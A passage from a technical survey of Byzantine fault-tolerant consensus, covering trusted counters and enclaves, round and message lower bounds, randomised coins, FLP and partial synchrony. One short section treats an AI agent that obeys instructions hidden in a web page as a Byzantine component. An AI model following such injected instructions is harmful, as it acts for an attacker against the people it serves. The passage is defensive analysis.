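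The counter never gives two messages the same number, but L could still certify a deposit as message 7 and a withdrawal as message 8, and send one to P and the other to Q. MinBFT therefore makes replicas process each peer's messages in order, without gaps. Q will not act on message 8 until it has processed message 7, so P and Q either process the same messages in the same order or stop processing L's messages. A faulty primary can still fail to assign an order to requests, in which case the other replicas replace it after a timeout.

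To tolerate one faulty replica, MinBFT needs three replicas where PBFT needs four. In tests by Veronese and colleagues, its peak throughput was 10 percent higher than PBFT's, but a single request on a local network took 2.3 milliseconds instead of 0.4. Their own Java version of PBFT took 1.8 milliseconds, so most of the difference came from the implementation. For these tests, they kept the counter in a separate virtual machine, which a malicious administrator could tamper with. A real security chip protects against that, but the one they used took 0.8 seconds to issue a certificate, which raised the delay to 1.6 seconds.

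### Fides

Newer processors offer secure enclaves, areas of memory that even the machine's operating system is not supposed to read or change. *Fides* (Xie, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses them to tolerate f faults among 2f+1 replicas, even when message delays have no limit. Every replica proposes a block of transactions in each round and refers to at least f+1 blocks from the previous round. Each replica's enclave holds a counter that prevents equivocation, a program that certifies the references, and a random number generator that helps determine the order of the blocks.

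Reducing the number of replicas made it harder to guarantee progress. Earlier protocols of this type require 2f+1 references, so any two sets of references have many honest replicas in common. With f+1, they may share only one, and an attacker can halt the system by delaying that replica's messages. Xie and colleagues prove that a system deciding in groups of two rounds may never decide, and that with groups of three the expected wait can grow in proportion to f. With groups of four, the expected wait is at most eight rounds, however large the system.

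Xie and colleagues report that Fides peaked at 400,000 transactions per second across four data centres on three continents and at 810,000 within one data centre. In the wide-area test with f = 20, Fides processed about 35 percent more transactions than its closest competitors, Shoal++ and Mysticeti, and over four times as many as Tusk. Part of that advantage comes from Fides needing only 41 replicas to tolerate 20 faults, while the other three need 61. In a separate test with f = 10, adding the counter alone raised throughput by 167 percent over a version of Fides with no trusted parts, and adding all three trusted parts raised it by 244 percent.

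The wide-area runs used simulated enclaves because some of the regions had no suitable machines. This probably made little difference, since real and simulated enclaves performed almost identically when Xie and colleagues added artificial delays within one region. A more important limitation is that Xie and colleagues assume the enclaves are secure. They tested crashes, delays and replicas that withhold blocks, but no replica with a broken enclave.

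### If the trusted part breaks

Attackers have broken enclaves. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) acknowledges that researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue extended an earlier physical attack to recent server processors. The attack reads the traffic between processor and memory. An attacker who extracts a counter's signing key can certify two different messages with the same number.

With three replicas, that is enough for L to split P and Q again, so the one fault that the system was built to tolerate can now defeat it. Xie and colleagues say that Fides can fall back to the rules for 3f+1 replicas if enclaves fail everywhere. Under those rules, 41 replicas tolerate 13 faults instead of 20. Operators can switch only after they learn of the break, and an attacker has good reason to keep it secret. If all the replicas use the same kind of enclave, an attacker who finds one flaw may be able to break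 them all.

*Making Speculative BFT Resilient* (2019) shows that equipping only some replicas with trusted hardware cannot raise the number of faults a system tolerates unless more than two thirds of the replicas have it.

### What a signature proves

A signature proves who sent a message, and a number from a trusted counter proves that the sender gave no other message the same number. Neither shows that the message is true. If a module that retrieves documents signs a false summary, every other module can verify the signature and agree on the false summary.

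A component whose key is stolen becomes Byzantine and counts towards f, even if its software still works correctly, because the thief can sign anything in its name. An agent that follows instructions hidden in a web page also counts towards f, even if nobody steals its key, because it signs the attacker's messages itself.

Keys also determine how many components a protocol can count. The Dolev–Strong protocol requires signatures from different signers, so ten copies of a model that share one key can supply only one of them. If the copies share a key, an attacker who takes over one can sign for all ten. Two healthy copies may also sign conflicting answers to the same question by chance, which their peers would take as proof of equivocation. Giving each copy its own key fixes both problems, but ten signatures are still weak evidence that an answer is correct if all ten copies make the same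 mistakes.

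## How many rounds and messages agreement must cost

OM(f) and the Dolev–Strong protocol both take f+1 rounds to reach agreement, and OM(f) also needs a huge number of messages. Later protocols need far fewer messages, but no deterministic protocol can guarantee agreement in fewer than f+1 rounds.

The limits below apply to synchronous systems unless otherwise stated. A quantity "of order f²" grows in proportion to f² in large systems. The number of faults that actually occur in a run is q, which in most runs is smaller than the number the system can tolerate.

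### Why f+1 rounds

*A lower bound for the time to assure interactive consistency* (Fischer and Lynch, 1982) gave the first proof that deterministic protocols, which make no random choices, need f+1 rounds to tolerate f Byzantine faults. The bound holds even if components can only crash, as long as a component may crash partway through sending a round's messages. *Synchronous agreement* (Aspnes) proves this with a chain of runs in which each run looks the same as the next to at least one non-faulty component.

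Suppose there are three components, A, B and C, one of which may crash, and they always decide after one round. In the first run all three have input 0 and nothing fails, so validity requires them to output 0. Now change the run one step at a time:

1. A crashes after sending its message to C but before sending one to B. C receives the same messages as before, so it outputs 0, and B has to agree with C.
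2. A crashes before sending anything. B sees no change from step 1, so it outputs 0, and C has to agree with B.
3. A's input changes to 1. A has sent nothing, so B and C cannot tell.
4. A's messages come back one at a time. Each time, either B or C sees no change, so the output stays 0.

A now works normally and has input 1, but everyone still outputs 0. Doing the same with B and then C leads to a run in which nothing fails, every input is 1 and every output is 0. That violates validity, so one round is not enough to tolerate one crash.

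In a second round, B could tell the others that A's message never arrived. The chain therefore has to silence B in round 2 before removing A's message, and restore B afterwards. Each extra round gives some component a chance to report the change, and silencing that component takes one more crash. With f crashes, the chain can hide its changes for only f rounds. The argument needs at least f+2 components, because with only f+1, f crashes would leave one survivor with no other component to disagree with.

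f+1 rounds are also enough if components fail only by crashing. In every round, each component sends all the others its own input and every input it has received. Since at most f components crash, at least one of the f+1 rounds has no crash, and after that round all the components still running have the same list of inputs.

Decentralized Thoughts (2019) proves the bound in the opposite direction by showing how an attacker who crashes one component each round can keep the outcome undecided. The attacker has to spread the crashes out to cause a long run. Random hardware failures are unlikely to be spaced so regularly, but an attacker who controls f components can time their failures.

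### Stopping early

A protocol can finish sooner when few components fail. Dolev, Reischuk and Strong (1990), in *Early Stopping in Byzantine Agreement*, proved that a protocol built to tolerate f faults still needs at least min{q+2, f+1} rounds when q components actually fail. A system built to tolerate 33 faults may therefore need 34 rounds at worst, but five could be enough if three components fail, and two if none do.

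It may seem odd that a run without faults needs a second round. Decentralized Thoughts (2024) explains this with 100 servers, at most one of which can crash. Change the servers' inputs from 0 to 1 one by one. At some point, changing a single server's input must change the output of a fault-free run. Say this is server 40. Suppose all servers decide after one round if they notice no fault. Server 40 can then send its message to server 7 and crash. Server 7 has heard from everyone, so it decides and stops. The other 98 servers don't know server 40's input, so they cannot tell which value server 7 chose. (This assumes that servers send their messages in a fixed order. If the order can depend on the input, a protocol that tolerates one crash can finish fault-free runs in one round.)

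The 1990 paper's protocol achieved the bound only for f of about √n. *Byzantine agreement with optimal early stopping optimal resilience and polynomial complexity* (Abraham and Dolev, 2015) gave the first protocol that achieves it for every f below n/3 without exponentially large messages.

A drawback of early stopping is that components may decide in different rounds. Dolev, Reischuk and Strong also showed that if all components must decide in the same round, for example because several motors have to move together, some runs without any faults still need f+1 rounds.

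### Why messages grow with the square of f

In 1982 Danny Dolev and Rüdiger Reischuk proved that deterministic broadcast requires honest components to send more than (f/2)² messages in some run. If they always sent fewer, an attacker could prevent some honest component from receiving any messages. The proof below follows Decentralized Thoughts (2019).

Suppose the sender broadcasts one bit in a system that tolerates 20 faults, and honest components never send more than 100 messages in total. Because the protocol is deterministic, a component that receives no messages always outputs 0, always outputs 1 or never outputs anything. Suppose that at least half of the components other than the sender would not output 0 if they received no messages. (Otherwise, swap 0 and 1 throughout.) Call ten of these components the deaf group.

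In **Run 1**, the sender is honest and has input 0. The ten deaf components are faulty. They follow the protocol, except that they exchange no messages with one another and each ignores the first ten messages it gets from outside the group. By validity, all honest components output 0. Since the honest components send at most 100 messages, at least one deaf component, P, gets no more than ten of them. P ignores them all, so it behaves as if it had received no messages.

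**Run 2.** P is now honest, and the other nine deaf components behave as before. The outside components that sent P messages in run 1, of which there are at most ten, are now faulty, but their only fault is not sending those messages. There are therefore at most 19 faults. P again hears nothing, so it sends the same messages as in run 1, and the components outside the group receive the same messages as in run 1. The honest ones among them therefore output 0 again. But P does not output 0, so the protocol fails.

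The honest components must therefore send more than 100 messages in some run. For f = 1,000, the same argument gives more than 250,000. Every component must also receive a message, which takes at least order n messages, so the full bound is of order f² + n. The bound applies to agreement as well as broadcast, because turning an agreement protocol into a broadcast protocol adds only about n messages.

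The faulty components in this proof only drop messages and never send false ones, so signatures do not remove the bound. Tolerating components that can only crash takes far fewer messages. *Reaching Univalency with Subquadratic Communication* (Lewis-Pye, 2026) cites protocols that broadcast despite crashes with only order n messages. The extra messages are needed when a faulty component can ignore some of its peers while appearing normal to the rest.

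Protocols now come close to these limits. Without signatures, the minimum is higher, at order nf messages, and a protocol by Berman, Garay and Perry uses order n² bits for any f below n/3. With signatures and f below n/2, a 2020 protocol by Momose and Ren reduced communication to order n² times the length of a signature. It uses threshold signatures, which can compress many signatures into one but need related keys created by a trusted dealer or a complicated setup protocol. With ordinary signatures, the best known protocols needed communication of order n³ until *Optimal Subcubic Byzantine Agreement with Plain PKI* (Dufay and Wattenhofer, 2026) reduced it to about n^2.3.

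### Weaker forms of agreement

A weaker form of agreement might need fewer messages. In weak consensus, validity applies only when every component is honest and all have the same input. At any sign of a fault, the components may all output a default value. The Dolev–Reischuk proof does not cover weak consensus, because both of its runs contain detectable faults, so the components could output the default in both.

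Civit, Gilbert and colleagues (2023), in *All Byzantine Agreement Problems are Expensive*, showed that even weak consensus requires at least f²/32 messages. Their proof considers an honest group A and two faulty groups, B and C, with f/4 components each. "Isolating" B or C means that from some round on, its members ignore every message from outside their group. The argument then has four steps:

1. If honest components send few messages, most members of an isolated group must output the same value as A. Otherwise the attacker could arrange a run in which honest components disagree.
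2. If B and C are both isolated from round 1, A always outputs the same default, say 1, whatever the inputs.
3. If all inputs are 0 and nothing fails, A must output 0. So there must be some round R by which A is committed to 0, even if B and C are isolated later.
4. Members of B and C cannot tell whether the other group became isolated in the same round as theirs or one round earlier or later. Around round R, the attacker can therefore make most of B output 0 and most of C output 1. A has to match both, which is impossible.

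Civit and colleagues then proved that a solution to any other non-trivial agreement problem also solves weak consensus without extra messages. A problem is trivial if some output is always allowed, so components can choose it without communicating. The quadratic bound therefore applies to every deterministic protocol for a non-trivial agreement problem, and weakening validity can reduce the number of messages by at most a constant factor.

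### Settling the outcome and delivering it

The Dolev–Reischuk proof works by keeping one component from receiving any messages. Lewis-Pye points out that the same proof applies to a much simpler task, in which every honest component only has to receive at least one message, whatever its content. This suggests that delivering the outcome may require most of the messages, while settling it could take few. An outcome is settled once no later event can change it, even if no component knows it yet.

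To test this, Lewis-Pye defines ε-agreement, in which a small fraction ε of the components may be honest and still end up with the wrong answer. Every honest component must output something, and two conditions apply:

- **ε-agreement:** all honest components output the same value v, with fewer than εn exceptions.
- **ε-validity:** if fewer than εn honest components have an input other than x, then v is x.

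By the theorem, for any fixed ε between 0 and 1/3, a deterministic protocol without signatures can achieve this with order n log n bits, provided f is less than n(1/3 − ε). With 1,000 components and ε = 0.05, the protocol tolerates 283 faults and leaves at most 49 honest components with the wrong value, so at least 668 honest components hold v. If every component then sends its output to all the others and takes the majority of what it receives, all the honest ones end up with v. That exchange takes almost a million messages and is the source of the quadratic growth in communication.

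The protocol splits the components into two committees, at least one of which has no larger a share of faulty members than the whole system. Each committee reaches ε-agreement by splitting again, and then advises all the other components. Components that already have strong enough support for a value ignore the advice. Berman, Garay and Perry's protocol has the same structure, but all components message each other at every level. In Lewis-Pye's version, each component receives messages from only a fixed number k of others. If it chose them at random, most samples would be representative. A counting argument then shows that some fixed choice of samples works for most components, whichever components are faulty.

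The result matters more for theory than for practice at present. The proof shows that a good choice of samples exists but does not construct one. With ε = 0.05, its inequalities give a k of more than 400,000, so it saves nothing in a system of 1,000 components. It does not save time either, because the second committee has to wait for the first at every level, for a total of order n rounds.

But because settling an outcome is separate from delivering it, the quadratic number of messages may be avoidable when only one user needs the answer. All n components can send their outputs to that user, who takes the majority, and this adds only n messages. This is not enough for replicas that must stay identical to process the next request, because each replica also needs the right outcome.

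### Rounds when components flip coins

The f+1 bound assumes the attacker can predict how honest components will behave. Coin flips prevent this, but how much they help depends on what the attacker can see.

The strongest attacker in the theory has unlimited computing power, which makes signatures useless, so f must be below n/3. It is adaptive, so it can choose which components to corrupt during the run. It also reads every message and every component's internal state, which is called full information. It is "rushing" as well, so it sees each round's coin flips before the messages arrive, in time to corrupt a component and replace its messages. Only future coin flips are hidden from it. An attacker who can read the memory of every machine in a data centre comes close to this, but one who has hijacked a few agents and knows only what they receive does not.

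In 1985 Benny Chor and Brian Coan found a protocol that takes order f/log n rounds on average against an adaptive attacker. In 1998 Ziv Bar-Joseph and Michael Ben-Or proved that agreement needs at least order f/√(n log n) rounds, even if the attacker can only crash components. After each round's coin flips, the attacker can crash about √(n log n) components to keep the outcome undecided, until it has used up its f crashes.

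The gap narrowed only when Dufoulon and Pandurangan (2025), in *Improved Byzantine Agreement under an Adaptive Adversary*, gave a protocol that takes order min{f² log n / n, f/log n} rounds. It divides the components into committees and uses a different one in each phase:

1. Every component sends its current value to all the others. A component that receives the same value from at least n−f components adopts it and marks it as decided. Two honest components can never mark different values.
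2. Every component sends its value again, with the mark if it has one. A component that receives at least f+1 marked copies of a value adopts that value, and with n−f copies it can also finish.
3. The remaining components adopt the result of a coin flip by the phase's committee. If this matches the marked value, all honest components now agree.

To flip the coin, each committee member sends everyone +1 or −1 at random, and each component checks whether the total is negative. In a committee of 100, an attacker who corrupts five members after seeing their coins can shift the total by ten. The attacker cannot change the result if the original total is more than ten above zero or more than ten below it, each of which happens roughly one time in seven.

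Spoiling a committee of k members takes about ½√k corruptions. If there are c committees of n/c members each, spoiling all of them takes about ½√(cn), which is more than f once c exceeds 4f²/n. The number of phases is therefore of order f²/n, with an extra factor of log n to make failure very unlikely. This is faster than Chor and Coan's 1985 protocol only if f is well below n/log² n. If a quarter of the components may be faulty, the 1985 protocol is just as fast.

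Efron (2026), in *Settling The Round Complexity of Byzantine Agreement Against a Full-Information, Adaptive Adversary*, proved that little further improvement is possible. The new lower bound is of order f²/(n log n), and the proof has three steps:

1. Add a short routine to the protocol so that once one honest component decides, the rest follow within a constant number of rounds.
2. Fix all the coin flips in advance, which makes the protocol deterministic. Some schedule of at most one crash per round then keeps it undecided for R rounds. There are only about n^R such schedules, up to a constant factor in the exponent. So for at least one of them, the protocol with random coins stays undecided with a probability p of at least about 1/n^R.
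3. Make this rare event likely. An attacker with full information can force an event of probability p by corrupting about √(n log(1/p)) components. Here that is about √(nR log n), so f corruptions are enough for R of order f²/(n log n).

The attacker in the 1998 proof has to crash new components every round because a crashed component is of no further use. A Byzantine component stays under the attacker's control, so Efron's attacker can keep using it. As a result, the new lower bound is the square of the old one. If a quarter of a million components may be faulty out of a million, and we ignore constant factors, the 1998 bound is about 56 rounds and Efron's is about 3,100. Chor and Coan's protocol would take about 12,500 rounds, and a deterministic protocol would take 250,001.

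Coin flips help far more against weaker attackers. According to Efron, protocols finish in a constant number of rounds on average, however large the system, if the attacker cannot see private states and either cannot read the messages between honest components or has limited computing power. If the attacker has full information but must choose all its victims before the start, on the order of log n rounds are enough for f slightly below n/3. Hiding the honest components' states and coin flips from the attacker can therefore save thousands of rounds in a large system.

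Randomised protocols can also use fewer than order f² messages. However, Decentralized Thoughts notes that they still need order f² messages on average if the attacker can see a message, corrupt its sender and delete the message before it arrives.

### Paying only for the faults that occur

Most runs have few faults or none, so they do not need the protection that order f² messages provide. In adaptive protocols, the number of messages depends instead on q, the number of actual faults. ("Adaptive" here does not refer to adaptive attackers.) *From Few to Many Faults* (Constantinescu, Dufay and colleagues, 2025) gives deterministic protocols for a one-bit decision that use order nq messages and order q rounds, counting q as 1 when nothing fails. They tolerate any f below n/2 in a synchronous network and below n/3 in a partially synchronous one. With 1,000 components and three actual faults,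 nq is 3,000, whereas f² is about 249,000 for f = 499, the largest value tolerated in a synchronous network. Components decide early in these protocols but may have to keep sending messages afterwards.

Constantinescu and colleagues also argue that the absolute number of tolerated faults matters more than the fraction. For example, corrupting more than 1,000 of 3,001 machines may be easier than corrupting more than 2,000 of 10,000. They therefore designed a second protocol for systems where f is much smaller than n. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it uses order n + fq messages, which is close to the proved minimum. They also show that this saving is impossible in an asynchronous network, where agreement takes order f² messages on average even if no component is faulty.

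*Optimal Adaptive Multi-Valued Byzantine Agreement* (Dufay, Paramonov and Wattenhofer, August 2026) extended this to values of any length L. All components first send short fingerprints of their inputs to a group whose size is proportional to f. The group then agrees on a value and distributes it in coded pieces. Components that already hold the value identify it by its fingerprint and don't need to receive it again. The protocol guarantees that only order f components lack the value, so the part of the communication that depends on L is about fL instead of nL. For a one-megabyte value, 10,000 components and f = 100, that is about 100 megabytes instead of 10 gigabytes, ignoring constants and logarithms. The method takes order q rounds.

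Components may also have some idea which of their peers are faulty, perhaps from a machine-learning monitor. Giannoulea, Papadoulis and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple Phase-King Protocol with Predictions*, give every component a list that labels the others as honest or faulty. The components use these lists to find an honest leader sooner. If the honest components' lists contain B errors in total, the protocol takes order 1 + min{B/n, q} rounds. With 1,000 components and about five errors per list, B/n is about 5, even if hundreds of components are faulty. Bad predictions increase the number of rounds by at most a constant factor compared with having none. But even perfect predictions do not lower the minimum of order f² + n messages for deterministic protocols, so a good monitor can save time but not reduce worst-case traffic.

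The table gives the main limits for agreement in synchronous systems. Entries marked "at least" are proved minimums, and the others are figures that known protocols achieve.

| Setting | Largest f | Rounds | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic, no signatures | Below n/3 | At least f+1 in the worst case, and min{q+2, f+1} with q faults | At least order nf |
| Deterministic, with signatures | Below n/2 | Same as without signatures | At least order f² + n |
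| Deterministic, with signatures and adaptive cost | Below n/2 | Order q | Order nq, or n + fq with logarithmic factors |
| ε-agreement, no signatures | Below n(1/3 − ε) | Order n | Order n log n bits |
| Randomised, attacker sees everything | Below n/3 | At least order f²/(n log n); order min{f² log n / n, f/log n} achieved | Order min{nf² log n, n²f/log n} |
| Randomised, with signatures, attacker cannot see private states | Below n/2 | Constant on average | Order n² on average |

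## When messages may be late: impossibility, chance and partial synchrony

The protocols that finish in f+1 rounds need a known limit on message delay. Without one, no component can tell a crashed peer from a slow one. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985), in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, proved that because of this uncertainty, no deterministic protocol can guarantee both that the other components agree and that they eventually decide if even one component may crash. Researchers call the result FLP, after their initials.

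The theorem holds even under assumptions that make agreement easier. No component sends false messages, and every message arrives intact and exactly once, though it may take arbitrarily long. Just one component has to decide, and the validity condition only rules out protocols that always give the same answer.

### The proof

A configuration consists of every component's internal state and all the messages still in transit. In each step, one component receives a message (or finds none waiting), computes and sends messages. A scheduler chooses which component acts next and which message it receives. A configuration is undecided if the scheduler's later choices can still lead to agreement on either 0 or 1, and otherwise it is committed to one of them. Suppose some deterministic protocol always reaches agreement despite one crash.

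Some starting configuration must be undecided. If none were, some sets of inputs would commit the system to 0 and others to 1. As in the early-stopping argument, we could then change the inputs one at a time until we found two starts that differ only in one component's input, say P's, but are committed to different values. But P may crash before doing anything. The others then never learn P's input, so they make the same decision from both starts, which is a contradiction.

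From any undecided configuration, the scheduler can deliver any waiting message and still leave the outcome open, provided it may take some other steps first. To see why, take a message m addressed to P and suppose that the system becomes committed whenever m arrives. Depending on what happens before then, it must sometimes commit to 0 and sometimes to 1. So there is a single step s that makes the difference: if m arrives just before s, the system commits to 0, and if m arrives just after s, it commits to 1. There are two cases:

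- If another component takes step s, the order makes no difference. Delivering m and then taking step s leads to the same configuration as the reverse, so the system cannot be committed to 0 in one order and to 1 in the other.
- If P takes step s, let P pause before either step. The others must eventually decide without P, because P may have crashed. When P resumes, it can receive m with or without taking step s first, but the others have already decided, so the outcome is the same.

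The scheduler can therefore keep the system undecided forever. It starts from an undecided state and serves the components in turn. For each one, it first takes whatever other steps are needed to keep the outcome open, then delivers the oldest message waiting for that component. Every component keeps running and every message arrives, but no component ever decides.

No component crashes in this run. The protocol fails because it has to allow for a crash, so the other components must be able to decide without P. Fischer and colleagues also show that if all crashes happen before the protocol starts and a majority of components survive, the survivors can reach agreement, even though they do not know at first which ones have crashed.

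Database engineers had long suspected something similar. When several machines had to agree whether to record a transaction, every protocol then in use had a "window of vulnerability", a period in which one slow machine could make all the others wait indefinitely. The theorem shows that any protocol for this task must have such a window.

### How likely is the endless run?

The proof shows that a never-ending run exists, but not how likely it is. To keep a run going, the scheduler has to choose a suitable order at every turn, forever. Fischer and colleagues suggested that practical systems could avoid the impossibility result by making more realistic timing assumptions or by requiring a decision only with probability 1.

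Danezis, Komatovic and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine Consensus in the Random Asynchronous Model*, studied agreement when nobody chooses the order in which messages arrive. Delays in their model still have no limit, but at each step a random pair of components is selected and the oldest message waiting between them is delivered. A deterministic protocol with 3f+1 components can then always preserve safety and finish with probability 1. They also report that some asynchronous protocols have run for long periods on ordinary wide-area networks without getting stuck, even though they lacked the random coins that the theory calls for.

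This is good evidence about ordinary congestion, but an attacker who can delay chosen messages can produce an order that is far from random. The model picks pairs of components at random because an earlier version picked individual messages, which let a faulty component influence the order by flooding the network.

### Ben-Or's coin flips

If an attacker may control the order of messages, the components can make their own behaviour unpredictable. Ben-Or (1983), in *Another Advantage of Free Choice*, did this with coin flips. The version for crashes requires n to be greater than 2f and repeats two steps:

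1. Every component sends its current value to all the others and waits for n−f values. If more than n/2 of them are the same value v, it sends everyone a proposal of v. Otherwise it sends a blank.
2. Every component waits for n−f of these proposals and blanks. If more than f propose v, it decides v. If at least one does, it adopts v as its current value. If all are blank, it flips a coin to choose its next value.

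Two values cannot both have a majority, so all proposals in a round are for the same value. If one component receives f+1 proposals of v and decides, every other component receives at least one of them, because it misses at most f messages. All components then start the next round with v and decide it. The coin flips can therefore delay a decision but cannot cause a disagreement.

Decentralized Thoughts (2022) describes the case of n = 2f+1 components, of which up to f may crash. Each component waits for f+1 messages and proposes a value only if they all match. Suppose A, B and C have values 0, 0 and 1, and one of them may crash. Each waits for two messages, including its own. A receives B's message and proposes 0, while B and C receive each other's messages and send blanks. A then keeps 0, but if B and C receive only blanks, each flips a coin. With probability 1/4 both get 0, and all three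 decide 0 in the next round.

For Byzantine faults, Ben-Or raised the thresholds and required n to be greater than 5f. Gabriel Bracha's 1984 protocol needed only 3f+1 components, the minimum. As Huang, Pettie and Zhu (2022) explain in *Byzantine Agreement with Optimal Resilience via Statistical Fraud Detection*, Bracha's protocol uses a broadcast routine that prevents faulty components from telling different peers different things, and honest components ignore any message that its sender could not have produced by following the rules. The attacker can still delay messages and choose the results of the faulty components' coin flips.

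That is enough to make the protocol extremely slow. Mizrahi and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Subcubic Coin Tossing in Asynchrony without PKI*, analyse the flips as a vote, in which every component announces its flip and takes the majority of the n−f flips it receives. Whatever the attacker does, all honest components see the same majority if at least (n+f+1)/2 of them flipped the same side. For 1,000 components, the probability of this in one attempt is roughly as follows:

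| f | Honest flips that must match | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 508 of 985 | 1 in 3 |
| 50 | 526 of 950 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 100 | 551 of 900 | 1 in 60 billion |
| 199 | 600 of 801 | 1 in 10^46 |

As with the committee coins in synchronous protocols, the surplus of heads or tails is usually only about √n, so 100 faulty components can almost always cancel it. Ben-Or proved that the expected number of rounds is constant if f is of order √n. If f is a fixed share of n, the expected number of rounds grows exponentially with n.

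### One coin for everyone

The long wait is avoided if all the components that need a coin flip see the same result. That result matches the proposed value half the time, so two attempts are enough on average. The components must keep the result secret until the proposed value is fixed, or the attacker could steer them towards the opposite value.

In Rabin's *Randomized Byzantine Generals* (1983), a trusted dealer flips all the coins before the system starts. The dealer splits each result into n signed pieces, any f+1 of which reveal it, while f pieces reveal nothing. A round has three stages:

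1. The components exchange their current values. Each notes the most common value among the n−f it receives, and how often it occurred.
2. They exchange their pieces of this round's coin and reconstruct it.
3. If the coin is 0, a component adopts the most common value if it occurred at least n/2 times. If the coin is 1, the value must have occurred at least n−2f times. Otherwise the component records "system faulty" as its value.

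With a single fixed threshold, the faulty components could push the count above it for some honest components and below it for others. The two thresholds are far enough apart that the faulty components can do this for only one of them, and they have to act before they know which one will apply. Each round therefore has at least a 1/2 chance of producing agreement. The components take four rounds on average to agree and have proof of it, regardless of n and f. But the dealer can supply only a limited number of coins, and when delays have no limit, the protocol requires f to be below n/10.

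Cachin, Kursawe and Shoup (2000), in *Random Oracles in Constantinople*, used threshold cryptography to make new coins as needed. Each component holds a share of a secret key and can use it to compute a share of the coin for any round. Combining enough of these coin shares produces a coin that nobody could have predicted. Their 2005 journal version describes a system that needs a trusted dealer only once, during setup, and can then process a practically unlimited number of transactions.

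Recent work has mainly reduced the amount of communication. An asynchronous protocol by Dufay and colleagues takes a constant number of rounds on average and tolerates any f below n/3. For a value of L bits, its expected communication is of order fL bits, plus terms of order n log n and f² multiplied by the length of a cryptographic key. The components still need a reliable list of one another's public keys.

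Mizrahi and Wattenhofer do not need that list, but they assume that the attacker cannot read messages between honest components. They use the vote on coin flips again, with committees as the voters. Each committee runs a communication-heavy shared coin among its few members and announces the result, and everyone takes the majority of the announcements. The protocol arranges q overlapping committees so that only about √q of them can have too many faulty members, whichever components the attacker corrupts. The vote can withstand about that many bad committees. For f slightly below n/3, the method needs communication of order n^(7/3), ignoring logarithms and key length, whereas earlier coins without public keys needed at least order n³.

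### Agreement without secrets

Shared coins like these rely on secrets, so an attacker who can read every component's memory and has unlimited computing power can defeat them. For decades, the only protocols that could withstand such an attacker throughout the run took exponential time. Valerie King and Jared Saia found the first polynomial-time protocols by detecting bias in the components' coin flips. To cancel a surplus of heads among the honest components, the faulty ones have to report too many tails repeatedly. This excess becomes implausible over many sets of flips, even if each set is plausible by itself, so the honest components can stop counting the votes of suspicious peers.

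King and Saia's first protocol tolerates f below n/400, but each component's computation grows exponentially with n. Huang and colleagues say the version with feasible computation needs about 870 million components for every fault. They raised the limit first to n/4 and then to n/3. Reaching n/3 was difficult because a component in a system of 3f+1 can wait for only 2f+1 components, f of which may be faulty, so the honest ones may outnumber the faulty ones by only one. Their protocol gradually reduces the weight of suspicious components. Some honest components lose weight too, but together they always keep more than the faulty ones, which eventually have none.

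The running time is polynomial but still very long. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it grows from n⁴ message delays to n¹² as f approaches n/3. With 100 components and a millisecond per delay, tolerating 25 faults would take about 10^8 delays, or a little over a day, while tolerating 33 would take about 1.4 × 10^20 delays, or more than four billion years. Much faster protocols may exist, since Efron reports that the best proven lower bound is only of order n.

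Fraud detection also requires the components to remember past behaviour. *On the Complexity of Asynchronous Agreement Against Powerful Adversaries* (Lewko and Lewko, 2013) considers an attacker who can repeatedly erase the memories of up to f components at a time, where f is a fixed share of n. It proves that a protocol with essentially perfect correctness and termination must then take exponential time.

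### Partial synchrony

The other main way around FLP is to assume partial synchrony, meaning that a limit on message delay holds from some unknown moment on. Dwork and colleagues point out that the limit only has to hold until the protocol finishes. Their methods also work if delay always has a limit but the designer does not know what it is.

It might seem simpler to choose a generous limit and treat any component that exceeds it as faulty. If the guess is too low, however, every component may soon count as faulty, and agreement protocols guarantee nothing about what faulty components decide. Dwork and colleagues instead designed protocols whose safety does not depend on timing at all. In the one for Byzantine faults with signatures, the components take turns as leader:

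1. Every component sends the leader a signed list of the values it can accept. A separate rule excludes values that would violate validity.
2. If at least n−f components can accept a value v, the leader sends v to everyone, with the signed lists as proof.
3. A component that receives valid proof locks v, which means that it will accept no other value, and confirms this to the leader. The leader decides v after 2f+1 confirmations.
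4. The components exchange their locks. A component releases its lock if it sees a valid lock on a different value from the same turn or a later one.

If an honest leader decides v, at least f+1 honest components have locked v. Any other value would need acceptance from all but f components, so these f+1 can block it. However late messages are, no later turn can produce a valid lock on another value that would make them release theirs. Once messages arrive on time, exchanging locks leaves the honest components with at most one locked value, and the next honest leader can decide. All honest components decide within 4(n+1) rounds after messages start arriving on time, and a small change to the protocol reduces this to order f.

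### Why signatures do not help when messages may be late

The earlier example of three replicas showed how one faulty replica can split two honest ones while messages are late, without forging a signature. Dwork and colleagues proved that no protocol can prevent this with fewer than 3f+1 components under partial synchrony. Suppose a protocol needed only 3f. Divide the components into three groups of f, called X, Y and Z, and compare three runs:

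| Run | Inputs | Faults and delays | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All 0 | Z has crashed | X and Y decide 0 |
| 2 | All 1 | X has crashed | Y and Z decide 1 |
| 3 | X has 0, Z has 1 | Y is faulty, and messages between X and Z are late | X decides 0, Z decides 1 |

In run 1, X and Y cannot wait for Z forever, because the protocol must tolerate f crashes. They also cannot rule out that Z is healthy, has input 0 and is just slow, in which case validity requires them to decide 0. The same reasoning applies to run 2 with the values reversed.

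In run 3, Y behaves exactly as in run 1 towards X and as in run 2 towards Z. Messages between X and Z arrive only after both groups have decided. X therefore cannot tell run 3 from run 1, and Z cannot tell it from run 2, so the two honest groups reach different decisions. Y signs both sets of messages with its own keys, so it forges nothing.

With a known limit on delay, X and Z could wait until they had heard from each other. Adding one component also defeats the attack. If X and Z have f members each, Y then has f+1, so at least one member of Y is honest and will not give X and Z conflicting accounts. If components can only crash, Y cannot give them conflicting accounts, and 2f+1 components are enough.

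### Acting by a deadline

*Byzantine Consensus in Asynchronous Message-Passing Systems* (Correia, Veronese and colleagues, 2010) reports that almost all of these protocols lose liveness but keep safety when an assumption fails. A partially synchronous protocol is efficient on a stable network, but an attacker can stop it for as long as they keep the network congested. A randomised protocol with a shared coin keeps making progress however slowly messages arrive, but it requires more cryptography, and the time it takes to finish depends on chance.

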